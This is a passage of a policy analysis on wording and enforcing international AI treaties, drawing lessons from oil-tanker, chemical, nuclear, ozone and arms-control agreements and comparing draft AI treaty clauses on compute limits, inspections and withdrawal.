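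An outcome-only duty avoids most false alarms because it is enforced only after harm occurs, but this weakens deterrence. Suppose that skipping precautions saves a government 10 units and raises the chance of an escape by 5 percentage points. If other states punish only after an escape, the penalty must exceed 200 units to deter the government from skipping them. The harm that the government itself would suffer from an escape might make up part of that penalty, unless the government had underestimated the danger.

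If a treaty gives states the right to inspect, they can easily see when a host refuses but may not know why, because the host could be hiding either a violation or military secrets. A guilty host will refuse if refusing has milder consequences than being caught.

### How much inspectors have to see

According to Gan's summary, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a state's security. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) explain in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* why this problem may be worse when AI overlaps with cyber weapons. Inspectors can count stored explosives without making them less useful, but cyber weapons depend on secrecy, so a state that lists its digital arsenal compromises it.

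Gan's model leaves out this security harm. At the start of the pause, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses about 0.86 to monitoring, for a net gain of only 0.64. If inspection also exposed secrets worth more than that to either country, that country would refuse to join.

The four sample clauses would expose different amounts of sensitive information. To verify the ban on large training runs, inspectors need to know how many chips a site has and how much computation goes into a run. In principle, they can learn this without seeing the model's parameters or the developer's methods. The risk-management duty requires much more access, since inspectors cannot judge precautions without knowing what a model can do, how its developer tested it and which weaknesses turned up. A rival could use that information to copy the model or attack it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that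 countries would have to solve several open technical problems before they could show one another that their AI systems have particular properties.

The outcome-only duty exposes almost nothing until a system escapes, after which investigators would want to see nearly everything about it. How much an inspection right exposes depends on the agreed terms of access. Short notice gives the host less time to hide evidence of cheating, but also less time to protect legitimate secrets. Rivals might accept a risk-management duty more readily if a neutral body read the files and reported only its conclusions, but they would have to trust that body to keep their secrets.

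Emery-Xu and colleagues compare types of governance rather than solving a game-theoretic model. They think restrictions backed by verification would address more risks than a regime that only stops the technology from spreading, but that verification may pose problems with no technical solution. They also consider an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but could erode national sovereignty. They conclude it is too early to tell which of these approaches is most feasible.

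### What states can do after a breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows states to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party can do this on its own. In a larger treaty, the remaining parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected party can suspend it between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of this last case, and a treaty pausing frontier training would probably qualify too. It would be easy to argue that a training run far above the limit is a material breach, but much harder to argue that a weak risk assessment is one.

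Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts, such as withholding trade benefits owed under another treaty, that the law permits in response to a breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, they must be proportionate, aim at restoring compliance, and not involve force. The commentary says that a state relying on its own assessment acts at its own risk, so a government that took countermeasures after a false alarm could itself be in breach.

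Responding too early is also risky. In the Danube dams case, Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending its treaty with Czechoslovakia. The International Court of Justice held that the termination was premature, because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river five months later. A state that ended an AI treaty over a rival's suspiciously large data centre could face the same objection.

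Sanctions that only withdraw favours do not require a prior breach. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions on all members, but the United States and China can each veto them. The Technical Governance Team at MIRI, an AI safety research organisation, proposes escalating from sanctions to cyber interdiction and then to seizing or disabling hardware. It would use these measures against any state moving credibly towards superintelligence, including those that had never joined the treaty or had withdrawn from it. Armed seizure would need a legal basis other than countermeasures. The team acknowledges that states with their own chips might join the race if they doubted they could stop the violator.

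Limits built into chips could make enforcement less dependent on a political decision to punish. The hardware paper compares chips that only report violations with chips that refuse to run prohibited work. If chips only report violations, rivals can respond quickly, but every state keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a very fast race could begin if the agreement ends. If chips refuse prohibited work, a state cannot cheat while the mechanism works, but if it finds a way around the mechanism, its lead may grow faster because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

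States also need a way to update the rules on chips of the second kind. The paper considers chips that lock down unless the approving states sign regular updates. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from this control could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Letting any one approving state extend the existing rules would prevent this. But a state could then publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension to keep some of its own chips running under the old ones.

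## The record of earlier treaties

Modelers choose the payoffs in strategic models, so these models cannot show how often states keep their promises. Older treaties on pollution and weapons give some evidence of how often they do. The most useful cases are pairs of rules with related aims but different wording. The closest pair comes from oil tanker regulation.

### Oil discharges and tanker equipment

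Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would fill some of its tanks with seawater as ballast, wash out others, and dump the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995) estimates in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* that about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage, was left clinging to the tanks. Tankers were dumping a million tons or more every year.

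Governments first limited these discharges in a convention of 1954. The U.S. Naval Institute (1976) reported that states unwilling to enforce the limits against their own ships mostly did not, and that states trying to protect their coastal waters were mostly unable to enforce them. The successor convention, MARPOL, set new discharge limits and required equipment. Segregated ballast tanks carry only ballast water, so it never mixes with oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one of the two, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both.

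| MARPOL rule | How a breach comes to light | Who can act on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No visible oil within 50 miles of a coast or in protected areas | Aircraft or naval patrols see it | Courts of the state that detects it |
| At most 60 litres of oil per mile elsewhere | Aircraft or naval patrols see it | Courts of the state where the ship is registered |
| At most 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per ballast voyage | Inspectors in an oil-exporting port find suspiciously clean tanks | Courts of either state |
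| Required equipment on board | Inspectors look, during construction or in any port | The inspecting state, which can prosecute or detain the ship |

All four rules are specific duties, and 60 litres per mile is as precise as any compute threshold, but compliance still differed. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) reported that tanker owners complied with the equipment rules at much higher rates than tanker operators complied with the discharge limits. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) draws on Mitchell's work to report that discharges from 1954 to 1978 were between three and thirty times the legal limit, while compliance with the equipment rules was "almost perfect". The discharge figure predates the equipment rules, so the two are not directly comparable. Mitchell's conclusion is firmer because it compares rules that applied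 to the same countries over the same period.

Tanker owners obeyed the more expensive rule, so cost does not explain the difference in compliance. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage. Careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 of oil per voyage, but operators broke the rule that could have led to this saving. Part of the reason may be that the saved oil belonged to the cargo's owner, often an oil company, while the extra work fell on an independent shipper.

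Mitchell credits the design of the equipment rules, which made violations easier to detect. Any port inspector could check a ship's ballast tanks, but it was rarely possible to tell which ship had left a slick on the open sea. Owners also feared detention, since a single day cost them about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Ports could detain a ship without persuading its home government to prosecute, and enforcement added little expense for governments because ports already inspected ships. The rules also prevented violations instead of only deterring them. A captain could break a discharge limit on any voyage, but a tanker with separate ballast tanks has no oily ballast to dump.

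Equipment rules block only the routes to pollution that their drafters anticipated, so a shipowner can comply fully and the sea can still be polluted. In 2003, the OECD cited an estimate that ships of all kinds, in routine operations, were still illegally discharging more than eight times as much oil each year as the Exxon Valdez spilled in 1989.

### Weapons banned by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans toxic chemicals unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and holds an amount consistent with that purpose. Both bans are absolute, but whether a particular stock breaches them depends on what its owner intends to do with it.

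The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto. In 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no Russian leader admitted the military cause until 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that it took defectors to expose the secret Soviet weapons programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification system, partly because inspections might have revealed commercial secrets. Under these arrangements, a lack of proven violations is very weak evidence of compliance.

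The chemical convention also bans weapons by purpose, but it adds rules about items that inspectors can count. It lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules and requires states to declare relevant stocks and factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, inspects these stocks and factories. A state may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, and only for purposes such as research. By July 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

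A state can evade a list of banned chemicals by using one that isn't on it. OPCW investigators found that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon, although chlorine is too common in industry to be on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a family of chemicals that the parties added to the schedules only in 2019. But the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and this general ban covered both from the start. The schedules made routine inspection possible, and the general ban kept states from claiming that unlisted poisons were legal weapons.

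Any party to the chemical convention can also demand a challenge inspection. The host has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has ever requested one, not even over Syria or Salisbury. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it is at least as likely that governments fear a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing. Because the right has never been used, the record can't show which explanation is correct. In Syria, the OPCW relied on separate fact-finding missions, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

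The chemical convention's better record is only partly due to its lists and inspectors. Governments negotiated it as the Cold War was ending, when they were more willing to admit foreign inspectors. A militarily useful chemical arsenal also takes tonnes of material and large plants, while a biological programme can grow what it needs from a small sample.

### Nuclear material and nuclear safety

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its parties from making or acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly check compliance indirectly, by testing whether a state can account for its nuclear material. Each state declares what it has and where, and the inspectors measure the material, watch it with cameras and compare the buildings with their declared designs. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount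 needed for a bomb, so even small discrepancies matter.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear safeguards have worked. The original safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, although every programme that inspectors missed was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. After Iraq, governments agreed to the Additional Protocol, which makes it much easier for the International Atomic Energy Agency to visit suspect sites. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but there have been only a few known attempts to cheat it, and some failures may have gone undetected.

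Iran's case shows that good inspection can achieve little. An Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed breaches. The agency cannot impose penalties, so it reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran then began to exceed the limits. In June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

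The Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994), which deals with accidents at power stations, imposes a risk-management duty. Its parties must take "appropriate steps" to ensure, for example, that operators put safety first and have enough qualified staff. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another about them in confidential meetings. The convention does not provide for inspections or give any body the power to declare a breach.

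Japan had been through several of these reviews before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. A commission of the Japanese parliament later called the disaster man-made and blamed the regulator's closeness to the industry. In 2015, the parties considered a Swiss amendment that would have required new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination beyond the site, but they could not agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Peer review may well have made reactors safer, since regulators learn from one another's questions. But nobody can calculate a compliance rate for a duty to take "appropriate steps", and outsiders can count little more than which parties filed a report.

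Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that whether governments pay for inspectors or settle for reports depends on whether they want to protect the victims of a violation and whether those victims can easily detect it themselves. A secret nuclear weapons programme threatens other governments directly and is hard for them to detect, so they are willing to pay for central inspection. A badly run reactor first threatens the people who live near it, and their own government may prefer cheap electricity to an outside audit. Dai warns against copying NPT or chemical weapons inspections into treaties where states have different incentives.

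### Phase-outs and self-set targets

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by limiting chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). It set numerical cuts from 1986 levels, and later amendments turned these into complete phase-outs, with CFC deadlines of 1996 for developed countries and 2010 for developing ones. Governments report their production, imports and exports of the chemicals every year. Parties must restrict trade in them with non-parties, and a fund pays developing countries to convert their factories. Almost all production of CFCs has ended.

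Atmospheric measurements revealed the clearest known violation. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, though reported production was close to zero. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Inspectors would have struggled to find the small foam factories that were using the gas, but instruments could detect it once it was in the air. Nuclear test bans can be verified in a similar way, because a network of about 300 sensor stations can detect the waves and particles from an explosion.

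Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state chooses its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. It must prepare and submit a target and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, but failing to achieve it is not in itself a breach. Experts review the states' reports, and the compliance committee must be non-adversarial and non-punitive. Most governments missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, which anyone could confirm in a public register. It is much harder to tell whether a government that submitted a target is trying to reach it. The International Court of Justice expects the parties to exercise due diligence, which gives claimants another basis for argument but does not set a numerical standard for measuring compliance.

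Downs and colleagues caution against giving the Montreal Protocol too much credit, because most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before ratification. They also cite economists who thought the protocol merely codified what polluters were already willing to do. This objection is weaker against the later phase-outs, which came after they wrote. Still, producers had found substitutes for most uses of CFCs, while no government can replace fossil fuels so cheaply. The two treaties therefore differ in the difficulty of the task as well as in the wording, and comparing their records cannot separate the effects of these differences.

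### Counting launchers instead of warheads

American and Soviet negotiators began by limiting launchers because missile silos are visible from space, while the number of warheads inside a missile is not. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers but left both sides largely free to improve the missiles, including by fitting several warheads to each one. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have cut the total number of launchers and bombers. Downs and colleagues calculate that it would still have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so each side could have complied with the launcher limits while its arsenal became more dangerous.

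START I, signed in 1991, used a closer proxy for the weapons themselves. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads and limited the total, so an inspector could calculate the "accountable" warheads by counting launchers. Some of the assigned numbers were deliberately unrealistic. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so the treaty total was lower than the real one. The treaty nonetheless cut accountable warheads by about 40 per cent and missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent. The parties also exchanged data, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and allowed inspections at short notice.

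New START, which replaced the earlier agreements in 2011, counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of assuming a fixed number. This made the count more accurate, but inspectors had to visit missile bases to check it. Russia halted inspections in August 2022. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023, and Russia suspended its participation the next month. Wasil and colleagues report that both countries said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could confirm that the other did. Russia's refusal was easy to establish, but without inspections nobody could be sure how many warheads the missiles carried. The treaty expired in February 2026.

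Baker also counts no known major failures in the inspection systems of START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors under those treaties may have had a simpler job than AI inspectors would, because both countries were counting large objects that took years to build and were hard to move unseen.

### The right to use and the right to leave

Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided a state keeps its promise not to build weapons. The article does not mention uranium enrichment, which can make fuel for a reactor or, if continued further, material for a bomb. Iran claims the right covers enrichment, and the United States has long disputed this. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent but did not settle whether it had a right to do so.

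A state cannot breach a right by using it, so Article IV mainly limits what other states can object to. Japan enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards, and the IAEA does not treat this as a breach. A state with worse intentions could legally build much of the same equipment. Until it diverted material or hid a site, its rivals could only argue about its purpose. The right makes the treaty more attractive to states without weapons, but it also lets them get closer to building a bomb without breaking the treaty.

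Article X lets a state withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but nobody has to approve its reasons. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of its original notice remained. Other governments answered that it had to give a new three months' notice, and some argued that a state already in breach could not use the withdrawal clause to escape its obligations. The Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea retract its withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea has tested six nuclear weapons since its 2003 announcement.

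The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, with much less dispute about whether it could. A clear exit procedure reduces arguments over whether a state has left, but it cannot stop a state that is determined to leave. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre to date took about four months to build and the remaining parties would need time to respond to a new competitor. Most of the 86 agreements in a survey Finke cites require longer notice. A longer period would give the other parties more warning but make some governments less willing to join.

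### What high compliance proves

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, two American legal scholars, argued in the early 1990s that states generally keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. They attributed most failures to unclear wording, a government's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They thought punishing such failures would be costly and would mostly leave the causes in place. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency, which they thought would deter deliberate cheating even without sanctions.

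Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that this shows enforcement is unnecessary, because states may choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They compare states to school orchestras that still make few mistakes after losing most of their rehearsals. The rehearsals may have been a waste of time, or the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

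Their model shows why deeper treaties might need enforcement. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other raises its tariffs again for a time. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. They also point out that the governments that agreed to deeper trade rules in the 1990s gave the new World Trade Organization penalties that were more automatic than its predecessor's.

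They also cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships by weight. They call it the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made, but it also had the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. The limits were precise, and ambiguity cannot explain why the cruiser was heavier than announced. But governments could not weigh foreign warships, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

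Some cases fit this view less well. Downs and colleagues admit that START I and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles made deep cuts without formally providing for punishment, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system had already reduced the wish to build more. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries needed money and technology to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The tanker rules support both sides, since port inspections made violations visible and detention made them expensive. For a cap on frontier AI, the concerns of Downs and colleagues seem more pressing. A state that could gain a lasting military advantage by cheating would not comply out of habit, although honest confusion about what counts as a training run could still cause many of the early disputes.

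Comparing treaties by their wording can also mislead because states may write precise rules mostly where checking is already easy. Precise treaties would then have better records even if the wording had no effect. In an invented set of 40 treaties, half cover activities that are easy to check, and compliance is 90 per cent on that half and 50 per cent on the other, whatever the wording. If governments write precise rules in 16 of the easy cases and 4 of the hard ones, average compliance will be 82 per cent for precise treaties and 58 per cent for vague ones. The 24-point gap would be due entirely to differences in how easy the activities are to check.

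Mitchell's study guards best against this error, because the countries, the period and the pollutant were the same for both kinds of rule. It still does not isolate the effect of wording, because the equipment rules also differed from the discharge limits in what they regulated, when an inspector could see it and what a port could do about it. The lesson is that treaties should regulate something inspectors can examine. A more exact discharge limit would probably not have helped much.

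### How far the comparison with AI goes

Baker thinks verifying AI training resembles nuclear arms control. Both involve government and company activity, secrets worth protecting, and states with large resources for cheating. Both may also require a national inventory of items with civilian and military uses. Specialised AI chips could have the same role that nuclear material has under the NPT. If engineers develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, Baker expects the remaining problems to be no worse than ones that nuclear inspectors have managed. Several draft AI treaties borrow from the nuclear agreements for similar reasons.

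The tanker case suggests favouring rules about installed hardware over rules about individual events. A requirement that every large cluster use chips with a built-in meter is closer to the ballast tank rule, while a limit on each training run is closer to a discharge limit, which the operator can decide to break on any day, out of outsiders' sight. But a port can hold a ship until its owner fixes it, whereas by the time a government seizes a data centre after a banned run, someone may already have copied the model elsewhere.

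High average compliance would also be less reassuring for AI than for oil tankers. The sea is still much cleaner than before if one tanker in fifty lacks the right tanks, but a single banned training run could be the one that the treaty existed to prevent. The NPT is a better guide, because a single secret bomb programme can defeat its purpose. Its inspectors missed several secret facilities before governments strengthened the inspection system.

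Proxies may also become outdated faster. SALT's launcher limits lost much of their value as each missile carried more warheads, and better algorithms will similarly weaken a compute threshold. Eight kilograms of plutonium can still do roughly what it could in 1968. A secret training run also leaves no atmospheric trace as CFC-11 does, although its electricity use and heat may reveal the site.

Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered every nuclear facility in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. An AI treaty could also start with a limited system and the authority to expand it. Nuclear inspectors, however, had decades to expand theirs. The Additional Protocol came in 1997, six years after Iraq's programme was discovered, and frontier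 AI developers go through several generations of models in six years.

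## How draft AI treaties word their obligations

Researchers and campaigners have written several draft AI treaties since 2023, and no government has adopted one. Scher and colleagues wrote one of the most detailed, which is the source of the 10^24 FLOP figure in (a). They first released it in November 2025 and published a conference version in July 2026. MIRI's *Summary* gives the same training limits as the original. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a companion text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

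Other proposals differ more in form. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty whose main provision is a ban on AI development above an agreed amount of computation. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which crossing a threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas (2024) prefer a framework convention, a broad treaty whose details states negotiate later. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asks governments to agree on things AI must never do.

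In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council makes the final decisions by consensus. It starts with two members, the United States and China. A technical body under it monitors chips and training and updates the definitions.

| Clause | Form | What a verifier must see | Who decides on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues, Article I: no party develops superintelligence | Specific duty in wording, but nobody can test for the thing it bans | A system able to destroy humanity, or an attempt to build one | Executive Council |
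| Article I: each party "prohibits and prevents" it at home | Specific duty to pass a ban, plus an outcome-only duty that a court might read as due diligence | The law, then any such project in the country | Executive Council |
| Article IV: no training run above 10^24 FLOP | Specific duty | The size of the run | Executive Council |
| Article IV: report runs above 10^22 FLOP and wait for approval | Specific duty | The report, the approval and the training code | Executive Council, after US and Chinese inspectors rule on approval |
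| Article V: keep all but small chip clusters in declared facilities | Specific duty | Where the chips are and how they connect | Executive Council |
| Article VIII: no prohibited research | Specific duty whose limits depend on judgement | What researchers are working on and how far it would advance AI | Executive Council, after the technical body draws the line |
| Article X: ask for a challenge inspection | Discretionary right, with a duty on the host | An approved request, and access within 24 hours | Executive Council |
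| Article XII: act against a suspected project | Discretionary right | Credible evidence, and a proportionate response | The acting state, then the Executive Council |
| Article XV: withdraw | Discretionary right with specific duties attached | Notice, and the removal or destruction of chips | The leaving state judges its reasons; the Council and technical body check the chips |
| Miotti and Wasil: no AI development above a compute cap | Specific duty | The size of the run | A proposed international organisation |
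| Scholefield and colleagues: audit models above a threshold | Specific duty | That the audit took place, with enough access | Not settled |
| The same treaty: pause models that pose unacceptable risk | Risk-management duty that becomes a specific duty once institutes decide | Test results and records, then whether development stopped | AI safety institutes judge the risk |
| Villalobos and Maas: general duties now, details in protocols | Mixed | Depends on the protocol | The convention's own institution |
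| Global Call: no AI able to copy itself without human authorisation | Sounds like a specific duty, but depends on undefined tests | What the system can do | Left to governments |

### Precise limits for an aim that nobody can measure

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, and only a successful attempt would prove it conclusively. An inspector could therefore make little use of the general ban without the articles that follow it.

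A legal presumption connects the two. If AI development exceeds the Article IV limits without the technical body's authorisation, the parties must assume that it aims at superintelligence. An accuser has to prove the size of the run and the lack of authorisation, but not what the developer intended. A hospital group that trained a medical model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP without authorisation would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence, and the text provides no way to rebut this. The group could have applied first, because the technical body can authorise larger runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

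The presumption covers only training. A state that hid chips or carried out banned research would break other articles, but a government would still need credible evidence that the work was aimed at superintelligence before it could use force against that state under Article XII.

The words "prohibits and prevents" create two duties. A government prohibits development by passing a law, which anyone can read, but it prevents development only if no laboratory in the country carries it out. Read literally, the clause would put a government in breach if there were one secret project, however hard it had searched. The Biological Weapons Convention instead requires states to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent", which sounds more like a duty of care. A court might read the AI clause the same way, as the International Court of Justice did with the duty to prevent genocide.

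Even the numerical limits need a lot of supporting text. Training can use different levels of numerical precision, so a developer might claim that 1.5 × 10^24 operations at 8-bit precision count as only half as many at the standard 16-bit. The draft uses whichever figure is higher, so this run would be illegal. It also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10^23 FLOP, because 50 to 100 such models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone can download some of them.

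These articles do not specify whether successive training runs on the same model count together toward the limit. Someone could give an old model twenty more training runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of 1.8 × 10^23. Each run would be too small to report, but the total would be almost twice the limit. On sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, this would take a little over four months. An annex could fix this by limiting the cumulative total.

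The research ban exists because better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in just over four years a developer could use 10^22 FLOP to match a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, and would no longer need approval. But the research ban is worded much more loosely than the training ban. It covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. A division of the technical body has to decide which projects count, and whether to prohibit them or allow them under monitoring.

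A whitelist makes part of this easier to apply. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques that the technical body has approved. Any unlisted technique is banned in these runs, whereas the chemical weapons schedules list the chemicals to be controlled. If inspectors find an unlisted technique in the code, they also have evidence that someone may have done banned research.

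The technical body can also pause an approved run if it finds "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, but the draft does not define "worrisome". The vagueness matters less for judging compliance here, because the state's duty is to stop when the body orders it to. The parties may still argue about whether the order was sensible.

### Who can inspect, accuse and act

The Executive Council's consensus rule weakens some of these precise duties. The draft does not require a member accused of a breach to stand aside, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its default by requiring every council member to agree before an inspection goes ahead.

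The sister text on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website creates a council of 15 that can approve an inspection by simple majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. A suspected country could no longer block an inspection by its vote alone, but the two countries that the treaty needs most might refuse to join on those terms. The sister text also says that parties "shall not" develop superintelligence, while Scher and colleagues write that each party "does not". French treaties often express duties in the present tense, but in English "does not" needlessly lets a reluctant government argue that the clause is only a statement of policy.

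Once the council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Officials can watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the host and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China receive everything the technical body learns, and both run their own intelligence operations, so each could reach its own conclusion about the other if the council were deadlocked.

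It could then act on that conclusion under Article XII, which lets a state take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort against a project that aims at superintelligence. The acting state judges the evidence first, and the council reviews the action afterwards. If the acting state has a seat on the council, it could presumably block any criticism. The draft therefore provides no independent judge for a dispute between the treaty's two leading members.

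The legal basis for a strike is doubtful. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence against an armed attack, but training a model is not obviously an armed attack. Parties promise not to treat a proper strike as aggression, but that promise does not bind countries that never signed.

When inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Article VII requires the owner to switch the chips off. This puts the burden of proof on the host. Inspectors then check whether the chips are running, which is simpler than arguing about whether prohibited training took place.

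### Caps, tiers and triggers

Miotti and Wasil's treaty is simpler. Scholefield and colleagues report its threshold as 10^21 FLOP, which sixteen H100s would reach in less than 18 hours. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the figure. In a companion paper, Miotti and Wasil propose reserving development above 10^24 FLOP for a single multinational consortium. An inspector applying that rule would have to establish who was training a model and how much computation they were using.

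Two other proposals have nearly the same structure, but one sets its limits in numbers and the other in words. Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody to train them above 2.5 × 10^25. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory and prohibit those above an "unacceptable" one. An inspector could assign a training run to one of Bilge's tiers from a count of its operations, but would need an agreed estimate of what the model might do to apply the Cass-Beggs proposal. However, a small model that is dangerously good at designing viruses could be in the top Cass-Beggs tier but below both of Bilge's thresholds.

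Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that combines a numerical threshold with a judgement about each model above it. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose and revise the threshold. These institutes or other public bodies would test each model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. The treaty would cover military and civilian models. Unlike Bilge's plan and Miotti and Wasil's plan, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

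The provisions are recommendations, not finished treaty text, and the central clause does not specify what happens when the institutes are unsure. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and if they determine that it does, governments should ensure that its development is paused. But an institute might find nothing dangerous in its tests and still doubt that they had revealed everything the model could do. It would then be neither convinced that the model was safe nor able to determine that it was unsafe. The developer could argue that it was free to continue, while a rival government argued that it had to stop. Adding a sentence that development stops until the institutes are satisfied would settle this.

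The proposal also lacks a rule for disagreements between institutes. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may get deep access only to models from their own countries, so they would have to accept one another's results. An American institute might judge American models and ask China to trust its conclusion. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

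The institutes may also ask developers for safety cases showing that risk stays below a stated limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year. A numerical limit would make "unacceptable" less vague, but it would still depend on estimates of risk, and it is uncertain whether safety institutes can make such estimates for AI.

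### Leaving the details for later

Villalobos and Maas worry that a separate treaty for each AI problem would produce fragmented rules. Under their framework convention, states would accept general duties first and specify them in later protocols. Duties could be precise where governments agree and the science is settled, and general elsewhere. For example, the convention could require every state to control dangerous AI development now, and a protocol could add a training limit two years later.

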